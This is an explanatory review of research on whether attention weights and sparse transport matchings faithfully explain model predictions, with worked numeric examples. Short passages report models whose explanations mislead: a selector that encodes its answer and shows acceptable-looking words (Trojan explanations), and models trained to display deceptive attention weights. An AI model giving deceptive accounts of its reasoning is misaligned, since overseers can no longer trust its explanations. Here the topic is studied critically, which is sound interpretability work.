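The exact-k variant needs strictly positive costs so that the plan sends as many parts as possible to the dummies. The relaxed variant needs some negative costs, because otherwise the plan could send every part to a dummy at zero cost. Swanson and colleagues use minus the cosine similarity as the cost in the relaxed variant, so two parts can match if their vectors point in broadly the same direction.

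### How well the small matchings predict

The ranking experiments used posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, and news articles from MultiNews, where two articles count as similar if they share a summary. Swanson and colleagues trained the model to give similar documents a lower total cost than dissimilar ones. For comparison, they trained attention models with the same text encoder, including one with sparsemax, a softmax replacement that can set weights to exactly zero. Precision at 1 is the percentage of searches in which the top-ranked document is similar. All figures are averages over three runs.

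| Model | StackExchange: pairs | StackExchange: precision at 1 | MultiNews: pairs | MultiNews: precision at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-k transport | 2 | 87.8 | 6 | 96.6 |
| Relaxed one-to-one transport | 3 | 81.8 | 19 | 94.1 |
| Ordinary transport | 8 | 86.1 | 48 | 97.2 |
| Attention | 23 | 88.0 | 637 | 96.3 |
| Sparse attention | 19 | 88.3 | 330 | 97.1 |

Cutting the pairs from 330 to 6 worsens performance on MultiNews by half a percentage point, which seems a very good trade. But the pair counts for attention probably make it look worse than it is. They include every pair whose weight is above 0.01 divided by the number of possible pairs, or about 0.00001 for two articles of average length, so many of the 637 pairs may hardly matter. A fairer comparison would keep only the largest attention weights and test the model again.

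An experiment by Swanson and colleagues comes close to this. It uses e-SNLI, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only the entries above a threshold and masked the remaining words. Attention's accuracy fell from 82.1 to 76.3 per cent, even with 37.9 per cent of the words. Exact-k transport with two pairs scored 81.3 per cent with 21.6 per cent of the words.

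The result shows that a display of only the larger weights leaves out something the attention model uses. It does not show that attention is the worse way to match sentences, because, as Swanson and colleagues acknowledge, the model was never trained with its small weights removed. Sparse attention did worst, falling to 63.5 per cent, but that fall is harder to interpret because its accuracy was only 75.0 per cent with all its weights.

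Agreement with human explanations was low. People had marked the words that justified each e-SNLI answer, and Swanson and colleagues compared these with the model's words using the F1 score, where 100 is perfect agreement. Attention scored 32.2. Exact-k transport scored 27.8 with two pairs, 39.8 with three and 35.4 with four. The human marks are an imperfect standard, since annotators chose words rather than pairs and sometimes marked only one of the sentences. Even so, changing the number of pairs shifted agreement by up to 12 points, while accuracy stayed between 81.3 and 81.4 per cent.

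A designer can also train a model to agree with the human marks. On MultiRC, the reading-comprehension questions from the first section, this training raised the F1 score for the explanations from 34.7 to 51.3 with two pairs, while the F1 score for the answers fell from 62.5 to 61.0. Such a model may well be more convincing, but the higher agreement does not make its explanations more faithful.

Swanson and colleagues asked eight people to rate 270 explanations of StackExchange matches. The explanations came from exact-k transport with two pairs and from two attention models, each showing its top two or three pairs. The raters found the attention pairs more relevant but also more redundant, and they rated transport higher for overall quality. One would expect this from the small example above, where the lowest-cost pairs use the same sentence twice. These ratings, too, measure plausibility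 rather than faithfulness.

### Enough, but not necessarily needed

For ranking, the claim that the pairs are sufficient is well supported. The score is the total cost of the selected pairs, and the model encodes each sentence separately. Deleting every unselected sentence therefore leaves the vectors and costs of the selected ones unchanged, and the same pairs remain the best choice.

The score may not depend on those pairs, because other pairs can replace them. Suppose two articles share five identical sentences and k is 2. The plan contains two of the five pairs, at zero cost. Deleting both leaves three more, so the total stays at zero. In the forum example, deleting B2 moves A1 to B1, removes A2 from the matching and adds A3 paired with B3. The total rises by 0.2, although the deleted pair had contributed 0.3.

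*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves a related result for graph neural networks, which make predictions about networks of connected items such as atoms in a molecule. For some tasks, the smallest explanation that is enough to identify the class has zero faithfulness, because a faithful explanation would have to include all the possible causes of the prediction. The paper measures faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.18. By this standard, trying to use very few pairs conflicts with faithfulness whenever a text contains repeated evidence.

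Other measures have the opposite bias. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) warns that tests which keep only the explanation can favour redundant explanations. For example, an explanation that showed all 961 sentence pairs would be perfectly sufficient but useless. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that two measures of faithfulness can even give better scores to opposite explanations of the same output, so the choice of measure can determine which explanation is judged more faithful. The sufficiency results for e-SNLI would be more informative if reported with the accuracy after deleting the selected words.

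A fixed k, like any top-k rule, can also force the model to return poor matches. With k set to 2, the exact-k model returns two pairs even for posts about unrelated subjects, so a display should at least include the matching costs. Swanson and colleagues chose k for each data set by looking at matchings in the validation data, so the number of "reasons" a user sees reflects what looked sensible to them. They report that performance did not depend much on k.

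The relaxed variant does not fix the number of pairs, so it can return fewer when the texts have little in common, but it performed worse on both ranking tasks. On e-SNLI it had the highest accuracy of the transport models, 82.4 per cent, but used 69.1 per cent of the words.

The link between pairs and output is weaker in classification, because the plan only selects and averages vectors, and a two-layer network turns the result into an answer. A selected pair has no fixed share of that answer, and its effect may depend on the other pairs. On e-SNLI, each word's vector also contains information from the rest of its sentence. Two pairs may be enough for a prediction partly because their vectors summarise both sentences. If so, the highlighted words would be a poor guide to what the model used.

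### When the selection gives away the answer

A selector that processes the whole text can compute the answer and encode it in its choice of words. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls this a Trojan explanation. For example, the selector might highlight the beginning of a positive review and the end of a negative one. The predictor could then answer correctly without using the meaning of any word, even though the highlighted text is its only input.

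They tested whether real selections contain such signals. A separate classifier tried to predict a model's decision from only the positions the model had selected, without the words. On film reviews from IMDB, where guessing gives 50 per cent, it was right 69.1 per cent of the time for the method of Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, and 54.2 per cent for FRESH, which trains the selector and predictor separately. On news articles with four topics, where guessing gives 25 per cent, it was right 35.4 to 42.4 per cent of the time for three methods.

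As Jacovi and Goldberg say, this doesn't prove that the predictor uses the signal. There could be a harmless cause, such as critics putting their complaints near the end. But the predictor can use the signal, and training does nothing to prevent that.

In their other example, which involves no code, a film review reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector classifies the review as "negative" because of the word "Iran" and then highlights "disappointed", which it has learned that people find acceptable. The predictor receives only "disappointed" and also answers "negative". The highlighted word is enough for the prediction, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the answer.

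Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, produced the same sort of shortcut with attention weights. Their model classified IMDB reviews using a query computed from the entire review, but it could attend only to the first five words and to four tokens, A, B, C and D, which they had added to every review. Because the four tokens appear in every review, they carry no information about whether it is positive. Yet the model gave A 68.0 per cent of the attention in positive reviews, and gave B, C and D a combined 93.4 per cent in negative ones. The layers after the attention could therefore predict the sentiment from which tokens had the weight.

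These figures were measured on the training data, for a model that added up the weighted vectors. When a more complex network replaced the sum, the four tokens got 17.0 per cent of the attention in positive reviews and 85.2 per cent in negative ones. The first five words of a review often contain little evidence of its sentiment, so training in this experiment favours the shortcut unusually strongly. The experiment therefore shows that the shortcut is possible, but not how common it is.

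Bai and colleagues propose two remedies. The first trains the later layers with random attention weights, freezes those layers, and only then trains the attention, so that the two parts cannot learn a shared code. The second gives training examples different importance to weaken the association between the attention weights and the correct answers. Both improved the explanations in their tests.

The ranking model of Swanson and colleagues is less exposed to this problem than a separate selector would be. No part of it processes both documents together before the pairs are chosen, and it chooses them using the same costs that make up the score. The e-SNLI model is more exposed, because its encoder processes a whole sentence before the matching and can put information about that sentence into any of its word vectors. Jacovi and Goldberg's positions-only test would be an easy check.

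Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the model first predict from the full text, and that a selector then find a passage from which the same model gives the same answer. This avoids the loss of accuracy that is common in selective models, which made 13 to 22 per cent more errors on IMDB. It also supports a more modest claim, that the passage is evidence for the prediction, though the model may have used other evidence that the passage omits.

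### Making attention itself sparse

A simpler proposal is to keep an ordinary attention model and replace the softmax with sparsemax. Sparsemax subtracts the same number from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the number so that the weights sum to 1. For scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, it subtracts 0.25 and gives weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, whereas the softmax gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

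Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested whether sparse attention helps to identify important words. They trained recurrent networks and small transformers on three text-classification tasks and estimated importance from gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change. They then compared the attention weights with the importance of the words and of the internal vectors that the attention combines. For the recurrent network on IMDB, switching to sparsemax raised the rank correlation with the vectors' importance from 0.77 to 0.98 but lowered the correlation with the words' importance from 0.36 to 0.31.

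Sparse attention therefore identified the vectors that mattered but not the words. The correlation with the words fell in four of the six combinations of model and task, though several of the changes are small compared with the variation between texts. Meister and colleagues also say that the influence of the words became more spread out as attention became sparser, but the correlations they print are negative, which would mean the reverse, so this claim is hard to rely on. They cite contrary evidence from Treviso and Martins, who found that sparsity made attention more useful as an explanation. They conclude that nobody should assume, without further evidence, that sparse attention is easier to interpret, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the doubtful claim.

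More recent work makes attention much sparser and tests it by intervention. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) add a gate to every attention weight in a trained language model. Each gate either leaves its weight unchanged or sets it to zero. They then train the model further to set as many weights to zero as possible while keeping its prediction error below a target. OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44 per cent of its connections between tokens, and its error rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

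Draye and colleagues tested which connections mattered by replacing parts of the computation and measuring how much the model's preference for the right answer changed. In GPT-2, a small older model, 9 attention heads accounted for 90 per cent of this preference on a letter-copying task after the extra training, down from 61 heads before it. Across several tasks, the sparse models needed 5 to 97 times fewer connections than the originals.

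This is compatible with the results of Meister and colleagues, because sparse attention can make the routes between internal vectors much simpler while the vectors still mix information from many words. The simpler routes are also found in the retrained model, and the original may have reached the same answers differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying model internals, lists the need for extra training as the method's main limitation. Draye and colleagues themselves warn against treating the sparse circuits as complete explanations.

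Guide Labs has built a full language model, Steerling-8B, whose output is a simple sum. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model adds up contributions from human-readable concepts, plus a part that no concept covers, just before it chooses a word. Guide Labs trained it on texts with masked words, so that removing an input in a test does not produce an unfamiliar kind of text. By the developer's own figures, its average benchmark results are within about 10 per cent of those of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times more computing power. The sum gives each concept an exact share of the output, but it comes after the transformer's attention layers, so it does not turn their attention weights into shares of the prediction.

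## Does a prediction change when the attention weights are changed?

The prediction often barely changes, at least in the recurrent text classifiers that researchers tested in 2019. Their experiments are good evidence that many predictions do not depend on one particular set of attention weights. They are weaker evidence about whether the words highlighted in a heatmap matter to the prediction, because most of the experiments changed the weights but not the text.

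The models in this debate use ordinary attention, without the sparse matchings or gates described in the previous section. Jain and Wallace mainly used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text forwards and backwards, so each word's vector can contain information from anywhere in the text. Attention takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns that average into a prediction.

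### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace first ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how far the prediction moved when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relation. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70 per cent of the pairs.

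| Data set | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and deletion, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, no recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Anemia (hospital records) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN (questions about news articles) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

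The ranges cover the two classes that the model can predict. The last column is for a model that processes each word separately before the attention layer, and its weights agree with the gradients much better. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM's weights agree less because each contextual vector can contain information from every word, while the heatmap assigns the vector's weight to only one.

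τ can be low even when the largest weights are on the right words. The average text in 20 Newsgroups has 115 words, which form 6,555 pairs. If attention ranked the five most important words perfectly and the other 110 at random, τ would average about 0.09, close to the figures in the table, because only 560 pairs include one of the top five. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that agreement may be strong among the top words. They reply that noise from unimportant words should also lower the agreement between gradients and deletion, which was more than 0.2 higher on average. This suggests that noise is not the whole cause. But for someone who reads only the largest weights, a comparison of the top few words would have been more informative.

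Gradients are also a questionable standard. Jain and Wallace say they do not regard them as the true measure of a word's importance. They computed the gradients with the attention weights held fixed, which leaves out any effect a word has by changing those weights. Deleting a word includes that effect but, as the "garden" example showed, underestimates the importance of repeated evidence.

Neely and colleagues compared attention with five attribution methods, including LIME and several gradient-based methods, in *Order in the Court* (2021). According to the survey *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), Neely and colleagues found only slight agreement among the methods and concluded that an explanation should not be judged by its consistency with others. They returned to the subject in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022).

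If the methods disagree, a low correlation doesn't show which one is wrong. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, gradients and deletion agreed better with each other than with attention on all but one data set. This is some evidence against attention, but both methods measure the response to a change in a single word, so they may miss the same things. The correlations are a reason to doubt the heatmaps, but directly testing what happens when the top words are removed gives better evidence.

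### Moving the attention from "waste" to "was"

In the second part of their study, Jain and Wallace kept the contextual vectors fixed, randomly reassigned the attention weights among the words 100 times, and recorded the median change in the predicted probabilities. For many texts the change was small, even when one word had originally had a large weight.

The film review from the first section is one of these. The model gives it a 0.01 probability of being positive, and "waste" stands out in the heatmap, but shuffling the weights changes the prediction by a median of only 0.006.

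Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed the prediction greatly. Jain and Wallace think that a few words in such a record almost determine the diagnosis, so the predicted probability of diabetes drops if those words lose their attention weight.

They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the prediction by at most 0.01, or 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the sets are identical and 0.69, the maximum, when no word has weight in both. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the original ones was close to the maximum. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01.

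Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a heatmap that highlights either one is misleading. They also mention two weaknesses in this argument. The attention layer might never produce the alternative weights by itself, and a prediction may have several plausible explanations. If there are several, they would want the model to highlight all of them, though they accept that others may be satisfied with one sufficient explanation.

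### Removing weights until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. For example, removing the largest of the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 leaves 0.75 and 0.25. Their classifiers choose among five or ten answers, such as a question's topic or a review's rating. Their test is less demanding than Jain and Wallace's because it only checks whether the weights rank the contextual vectors correctly, regardless of which words those vectors represent.

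They compared removing the largest weight with removing one at random. The largest weight nearly always had more effect, and most of the exceptions were near-ties. But even when the two weights differed by 0.4, their effects were often almost the same.

Some of the models first combine words into sentence vectors and then attend to the sentences. In those with a recurrent network, removing the sentence with the largest attention weight changed the decision for only about 9 to 14 per cent of texts, depending on the data set. Serrano and Smith find this surprising, since these models typically attend to ten sentences or fewer. They think this is partly because the texts repeat evidence. For example, a question about sport may contain several sentences that are each enough to identify the topic.

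Next, they removed weights from the largest downwards until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They also removed weights in random order, in order of gradient, and in order of gradient multiplied by weight. The attention order often needed fewer removals than the random order. But in ten of the 16 models that mix context into their vectors, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, this happened at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse.

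Gradients have an advantage in this comparison because they have a sign. Ranking by gradient can put the vectors that support the decision first, whereas a large attention weight may fall on a vector that counts against it, as the next section explains. Removing such a vector makes the decision harder to change. This does little to defend heatmaps, though, because a person looking at the weights can't see the sign either.

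Some models that attend directly to words kept their original decision for at least half of the texts until almost every attention weight had been removed. These texts often have hundreds of words, and the softmax gives most words tiny weights, so a display of the few largest weights would have shown very little of what could keep the decision the same.

Predictions flipped much sooner when each vector could draw on only a few neighbouring words, and sooner still when it contained no context. Without context, attention generally ranked the vectors at least as well as gradients did. This fits the last column of Jain and Wallace's results. In both studies, the weights better indicate which words matter to a prediction when each vector represents only its own word.

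### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but object to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace ran that search separately for each text, after disconnecting the weights from the part of the model that computes them. They therefore did not show that any single trained model would produce all the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter propose four tests that take the whole model into account and run them on BiLSTM classifiers.

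"Attention Is Not Not Explanation" first tests whether the model needs attention at all, by comparing it with a version trained with the same weight on every word. With equal weights, the F1 score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB. It fell less on two sets of news texts, from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. The paper leaves both news data sets out of its later tests, because attention can't explain much in a model that does nearly as well without it.

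20 Newsgroups is also where Jain and Wallace found the weakest correlations, so their most striking figures come from a model in which attention made little difference. Leaving the dataset out makes sense for testing whether attention can ever explain a prediction, but less sense for deciding whether to trust a heatmap, because a developer who never tried equal weights could easily publish one for this model.

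In the second test, eight copies of each model were trained from different random starting points. If ordinary retraining changes the weights a great deal, it is less impressive that a deliberate search can change them too. On SST, the weights stayed surprisingly similar between copies. On the diabetes records, they varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those patients look less unusual.

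The third test transfers the weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. Wiegreffe and Pinter fixed the weights for each text in advance and trained the simpler model to classify the texts with them. The F1 scores were:

| Weights in the simpler model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
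| Taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that the BiLSTM's weights contain a measure of each word's importance that doesn't depend on the model.

The adversarial BiLSTM in the last row comes from the fourth test. Here they trained a complete model to match the original's predictions while using different attention weights. For each text, training minimises

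(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in weights)

where λ sets how strongly the model must avoid the original weights. One set of parameters has to work for all texts, so this is much harder than Jain and Wallace's search.

The adversarial model still largely succeeded. On IMDB, its attention weights reached an average divergence of 0.615 from the original weights, out of a maximum of about 0.69, with an F1 score of 0.905. Raising λ further increased the divergence to 0.691 and lowered the score to 0.888. A trained model can therefore classify film reviews nearly as well with almost completely different attention weights. On the diabetes records, the F1 score dropped more, from 0.775 to 0.690, at a divergence of 0.646.

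Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that these results should concern anyone who expects attention to give the one faithful explanation of a prediction. But they argue in defence of attention that the adversarial weights were mostly poor guides for the simpler model, as the last row of the table shows. The adversarial weights did work as well as the originals on anemia, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to a few highly predictive words that even the adversarial model could not easily avoid.

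This defence shows only that the original weights contain useful information about the task. A word can be useful for classifying a text even if the BiLSTM didn't rely on it. The BiLSTM had also processed the whole text before it set the weights, so the weights could have encoded the answer in the way that Bai and colleagues demonstrated with their four added tokens. The adversarial weights also belong to a different model, and they might describe its computation as faithfully as the original weights describe the original model's, even if they don't help another model.

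Wiegreffe and Pinter's full results may include better evidence for their side. With λ at zero, the new models were trained only to match the original model's predictions, not its attention weights. Their weights still ended up close to the original's, with average divergences between 0.043 and 0.098. Very different weights would have worked on some of these data sets, but training did not produce them unless the objective encouraged a difference.

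### What equal outputs prove

Some alternative weights will exist for almost any text, because the models have so much freedom. Jain and Wallace's final layer computes a score from the weighted average of the vectors, which is the same as averaging the scores that the vectors would get individually. Suppose three words have individual scores of −5, −4 and −6, where a negative score means a negative review:

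| | First word | Second word | Third word | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual score | −5 | −4 | −6 | |
| Original weights | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −5 |
| Alternative weights | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −5 |

Both sets of weights give a probability of 0.007 that the review is positive. In general, the weights only have to satisfy two equations to keep the prediction the same, one for their sum and one for the score. An average IMDB review has 179 words, which leaves 177 independent ways to adjust the weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter make the same point less formally. Alternative weights are therefore to be expected, and the experiments add evidence of how far they can be from the original weights.

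In the example, the first word's vector supplied −4.5 of the total of −5 when the model ran with its original weights, and the existence of alternative weights doesn't change that. Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that attention offers "an explanation", and that a second explanation does not make the first one false. Jain and Wallace's claim that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible goes too far, because two pieces of evidence can each be enough for the same prediction.

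But people usually take a heatmap to mean more than that a word contributed. They take it to mean that the model called the review negative because it concentrated on "waste" and not on something else. That claim is false if the model would have given the same answer with its attention almost anywhere, so Jain and Wallace's experiment is a fair test of it, whether or not the model would ever have produced the alternative weights by itself. Bibal and colleagues cite a stricter view, from Ju and colleagues, that a model with manipulated weights is no longer a trained model, so manipulating them is meaningless. This seems too strong, since researchers routinely learn about a system by putting it into states it wouldn't reach unaided, although the result is harder to interpret when the state is very unusual.

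The word "waste" stayed in the text throughout, so none of this tests the claim that the prediction depends on it. The vector at "was" may have contained information about "waste".

Bibal and colleagues also report a philosophical objection by Grimsley and colleagues, who argue that attention weights alone can never be a causal explanation because nobody can isolate the attention layer's effect from the rest of the model. This is a reason to test the layer together with what comes before and after it, as Wiegreffe and Pinter tried to do. Such tests are needed even more because Pruthi and colleagues showed in 2020 that developers can train models to display misleading weights.

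### One input text or two

*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth et al., 2019) argues that attention looked so uninformative because most of these experiments classify a single text. In a single-text classifier, the query is the same for every input, so a word's weight depends only on that word's own vector, apart from the rescaling that makes the weights sum to 1. The attention layer is then a gate that multiplies each vector by a number computed from that vector. Earlier layers could have much the same effect by making some vectors larger than others, so the model can often work without the gate.

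When a model reads two texts, such as a story and a question, the attention query comes from the second, so the same word in the story can get a different weight for each question. Suppose the model uses the question only to compute this query. If all the weights were equal, the average of the story's vectors would be the same whether the question was about Sandra or John, and so would the answer. When the right answers differ, the model can give both only if its weights depend on the question.

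According to Bibal and colleagues, altering the weights in tasks with two texts did much more damage, and the weights agreed with other measures of importance. Vashishth and colleagues also found that altering the weights only after training did more damage than altering them during training as well. This suggests that the later layers can adapt to unusual weights during training, which supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to changing the weights of a trained model.

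Jain and Wallace's results fit this account only in part. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that shuffling the weights considerably changed the answers to the CNN questions, as one would expect, and that in Jain and Wallace's question-answering examples, the alternative weights moved to another occurrence of the right word. In Sandra's story, that would mean moving from the second "garden" to the first, a much smaller change of explanation than moving from "waste" to "was". But the rank correlations for the CNN questions were only 0.16 to 0.20, lower than for most of the single-text tasks. Perhaps the model's answers depended on its attention to a few words in a long article, while the ranking of all the other words was close to random.

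The number of texts is probably not the deciding factor. Diabetes prediction uses a single text, yet the model relied on attention there, and shuffling the weights changed its positive predictions. Attention can matter a great deal if only a few words carry the evidence. A more useful question may be whether the model could reach the same answer in another way, and having a second text is one common reason it could not.

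Even when a model needs the match between two texts, the weights may not reveal why it chose its answer. *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models* (Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli, 2018) gives an example in which a model compares one sentence with three others. The model correctly reaches a different decision about each, but the three heatmaps of the weights look much the same. They show which words the model aligned, and they would look equally convincing beside the wrong decision. This is a single example chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

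### Shifting attention in language models

The gate argument does not apply to self-attention, where every position computes its own query. Language models also have many heads and layers, but in 2022 Bibal and colleagues could cite only a few studies of attention as an explanation in models with several heads. The 2019 results are therefore a poor basis for conclusions about current systems.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, July 2026) describes an attempt to shift attention in small language models and see whether their behaviour changed. The models were GPT-2, two Llama 3.2 models with about 1 and 3 billion parameters, and OPT-1.3B. Dangal and Shakya hypothesised that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help carry information across a sentence. If so, more attention to these function words might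 help a model use words further back.

Dangal and Shakya added a fixed amount to the score of every function word before the softmax, in all heads and layers. The largest amount, 2, raised attention to function words five tokens back by 16 to 24 per cent. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model showed no significant improvement at any distance. The larger Llama model got worse by up to 5 percentage points, although this result comes from only two runs. OPT improved by an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got slightly worse beyond that. They conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does rather than controlling it.

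The experiment is less decisive than this conclusion suggests. Dangal and Shakya checked the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but several of the most important results are for distances of 40 to 90. The size of the shift is also odd. Adding 2 to a score multiplies the word's weight by about 7.4 before the row is rescaled, so a rise of only 16 to 24 per cent in a single row would mean that function words already had about four-fifths of the attention. The paper also reports the effects on behaviour as changes in "degradation", but the only formula it gives for this is a ratio of attention weights, so it is unclear how far the experiment measured behaviour at all.

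They also tested whether models whose attention falls faster with distance are worse at retrieving facts. Each test gave a model four invented facts and counted how often it ranked the right name above the other three, which would happen 25 per cent of the time by chance. The results at a distance of 80 tokens were:

| Model | Fall in average attention between 5 and 80 tokens | Right name ranked first |
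|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

In the table comparing Llama and OPT, the model that kept more of its attention at long range also retrieved more facts. Dangal and Shakya say instead that the difference between the two models is the opposite of what their attention weights would lead us to expect. Three models are far too few to establish a connection, especially as GPT-2 is about a tenth of the size of the others. Llama and OPT both retrieved more facts as the distance grew, from about 36 per cent at 10 tokens, while their average attention fell, which is better evidence for Dangal and Shakya's view. But increasing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts, so this comparison is also confounded.

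Dangal and Shakya got their most interesting result by changing the text. Inserting commas between neighbouring content words, roughly where a clause might end, harmed predictions less than inserting random content words. In GPT-2, the probability of the target word 80 tokens away fell by 0.007 with the commas and by 0.029 with the random words. They suggest that a new comma gives the model an additional vector to gather information in, whereas extra attention to an existing comma only reuses its vector. This is plausible, but they inserted the random words at random positions, so position may explain part of the difference.

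*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares attention in a language model's successes and failures without changing the attention weights. The model was instructed not to use a particular word. In the cases where it was most likely to use the word anyway, the word's mention in the instruction received an average of 1.1 per cent of the attention when the model failed and 1.2 per cent when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.6 per cent in both. These averages are too similar to predict whether the model would obey.

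Both 2026 studies average attention over all heads, however, which can hide a single head that strongly affects the prediction. If one head in a hundred put all its weight on the forbidden word and the others put none there, the average would be 1 per cent. The average would be the same if every head put 1 per cent of its weight on the word. Changing a single head could have a large effect in the first case, but would probably have very little in the second.

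## Why can an input with a large weight contribute little, or count against the prediction?

An attention head multiplies each input's value vector by its weight and adds up the results. An input with a large weight therefore contributes little if its value vector is short, and it counts against the prediction if the vector lowers the predicted answer's score. Both are common in trained models. In many language models, the largest weights fall on the first token, whose value vector is close to zero.

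### Weight times value

Suppose an answer's score depends on one head, which attends to three inputs. In the table, an input's push is the score the answer would get if that input had all the weight.

| Input | Weight | Push | Contribution | Score after deleting this input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Second | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | −0.456 |
| Third | 0.1 | −4 | −0.40 | 0.483 |
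| Total | 1.0 | | 0.035 | |

The first input has 70 per cent of the weight but contributes less than a tenth as much as the second. The third has the smallest weight, yet it lowers the score by as much as the second raises it. A heatmap of the weights would therefore highlight the input that affects the score least. Similarly, in optimal transport, a large mass moved a short distance can add little to the total cost. Unlike a distance, though, an input's effect on the score can be negative.

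The last column shows what happens if someone deletes an input and the softmax rescales the other weights to sum to 1. Deleting the third input leaves contributions of 0.435, which rescaling turns into 0.435 / 0.9 = 0.483. In general, if the total score is S, deleting an input with weight w and push s changes the score by

w (S − s) / (1 − w)

Deleting an input raises the score if its push is below the total score, even if the push is positive, and lowers the score if its push is above the total. If two inputs have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and pushes of 1 and 2, the total score is 1.3. The first input contributes 0.7 of that, but deleting it raises the score to 2 because the second input then gets all the weight. In the same way, a student with a low but positive mark brings down the class average. "Counts against the prediction" can therefore mean that an input's contribution is negative,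 or that the score would be higher without the input.

In a real transformer, a value vector's effect on the answer depends on the later layers. The head multiplies the value vector by another matrix and adds the result to the vector at the current position, which the later layers then process.

### Measuring the length of the vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a correction that doesn't require tracing the later layers. They replace each attention weight α with the length, or norm, of the weighted vector:

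‖αv‖ = α‖v‖

Here v is the value vector after the head's last matrix transforms it. In BERT, large attention weights often fall on special tokens, such as the separator between sentences. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens have short vectors, so they contribute little. In a translation model, the lengths of the weighted vectors also gave reasonable alignments between source words and their translations.

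More recent measurements suggest that the correction can change a ranking substantially. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, trained small language models and measured how much attention went to the shortest quarter of each head's value vectors. If attention were unrelated to length, the share would be about 25 per cent, but it was 36 per cent in a model with 124 million parameters and 46 per cent in one with 350 million. Each figure comes from a single training run.

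Length still leaves out direction. Suppose the value vectors in the worked example have a second coordinate that doesn't affect this answer, so that they are (0.05, 3), (2, 0) and (−4, 0). Their weighted lengths are 2.1, 0.4 and 0.4. The first input again ranks highest, although it still contributes only 0.035 to the answer. The other two tie, but one supports the answer and the other opposes it, and their contributions cancel exactly. The 2.1 doesn't explain this answer, but it correctly measures how much the first input changes the head's output, and that change might matter for another answer or in a later layer.

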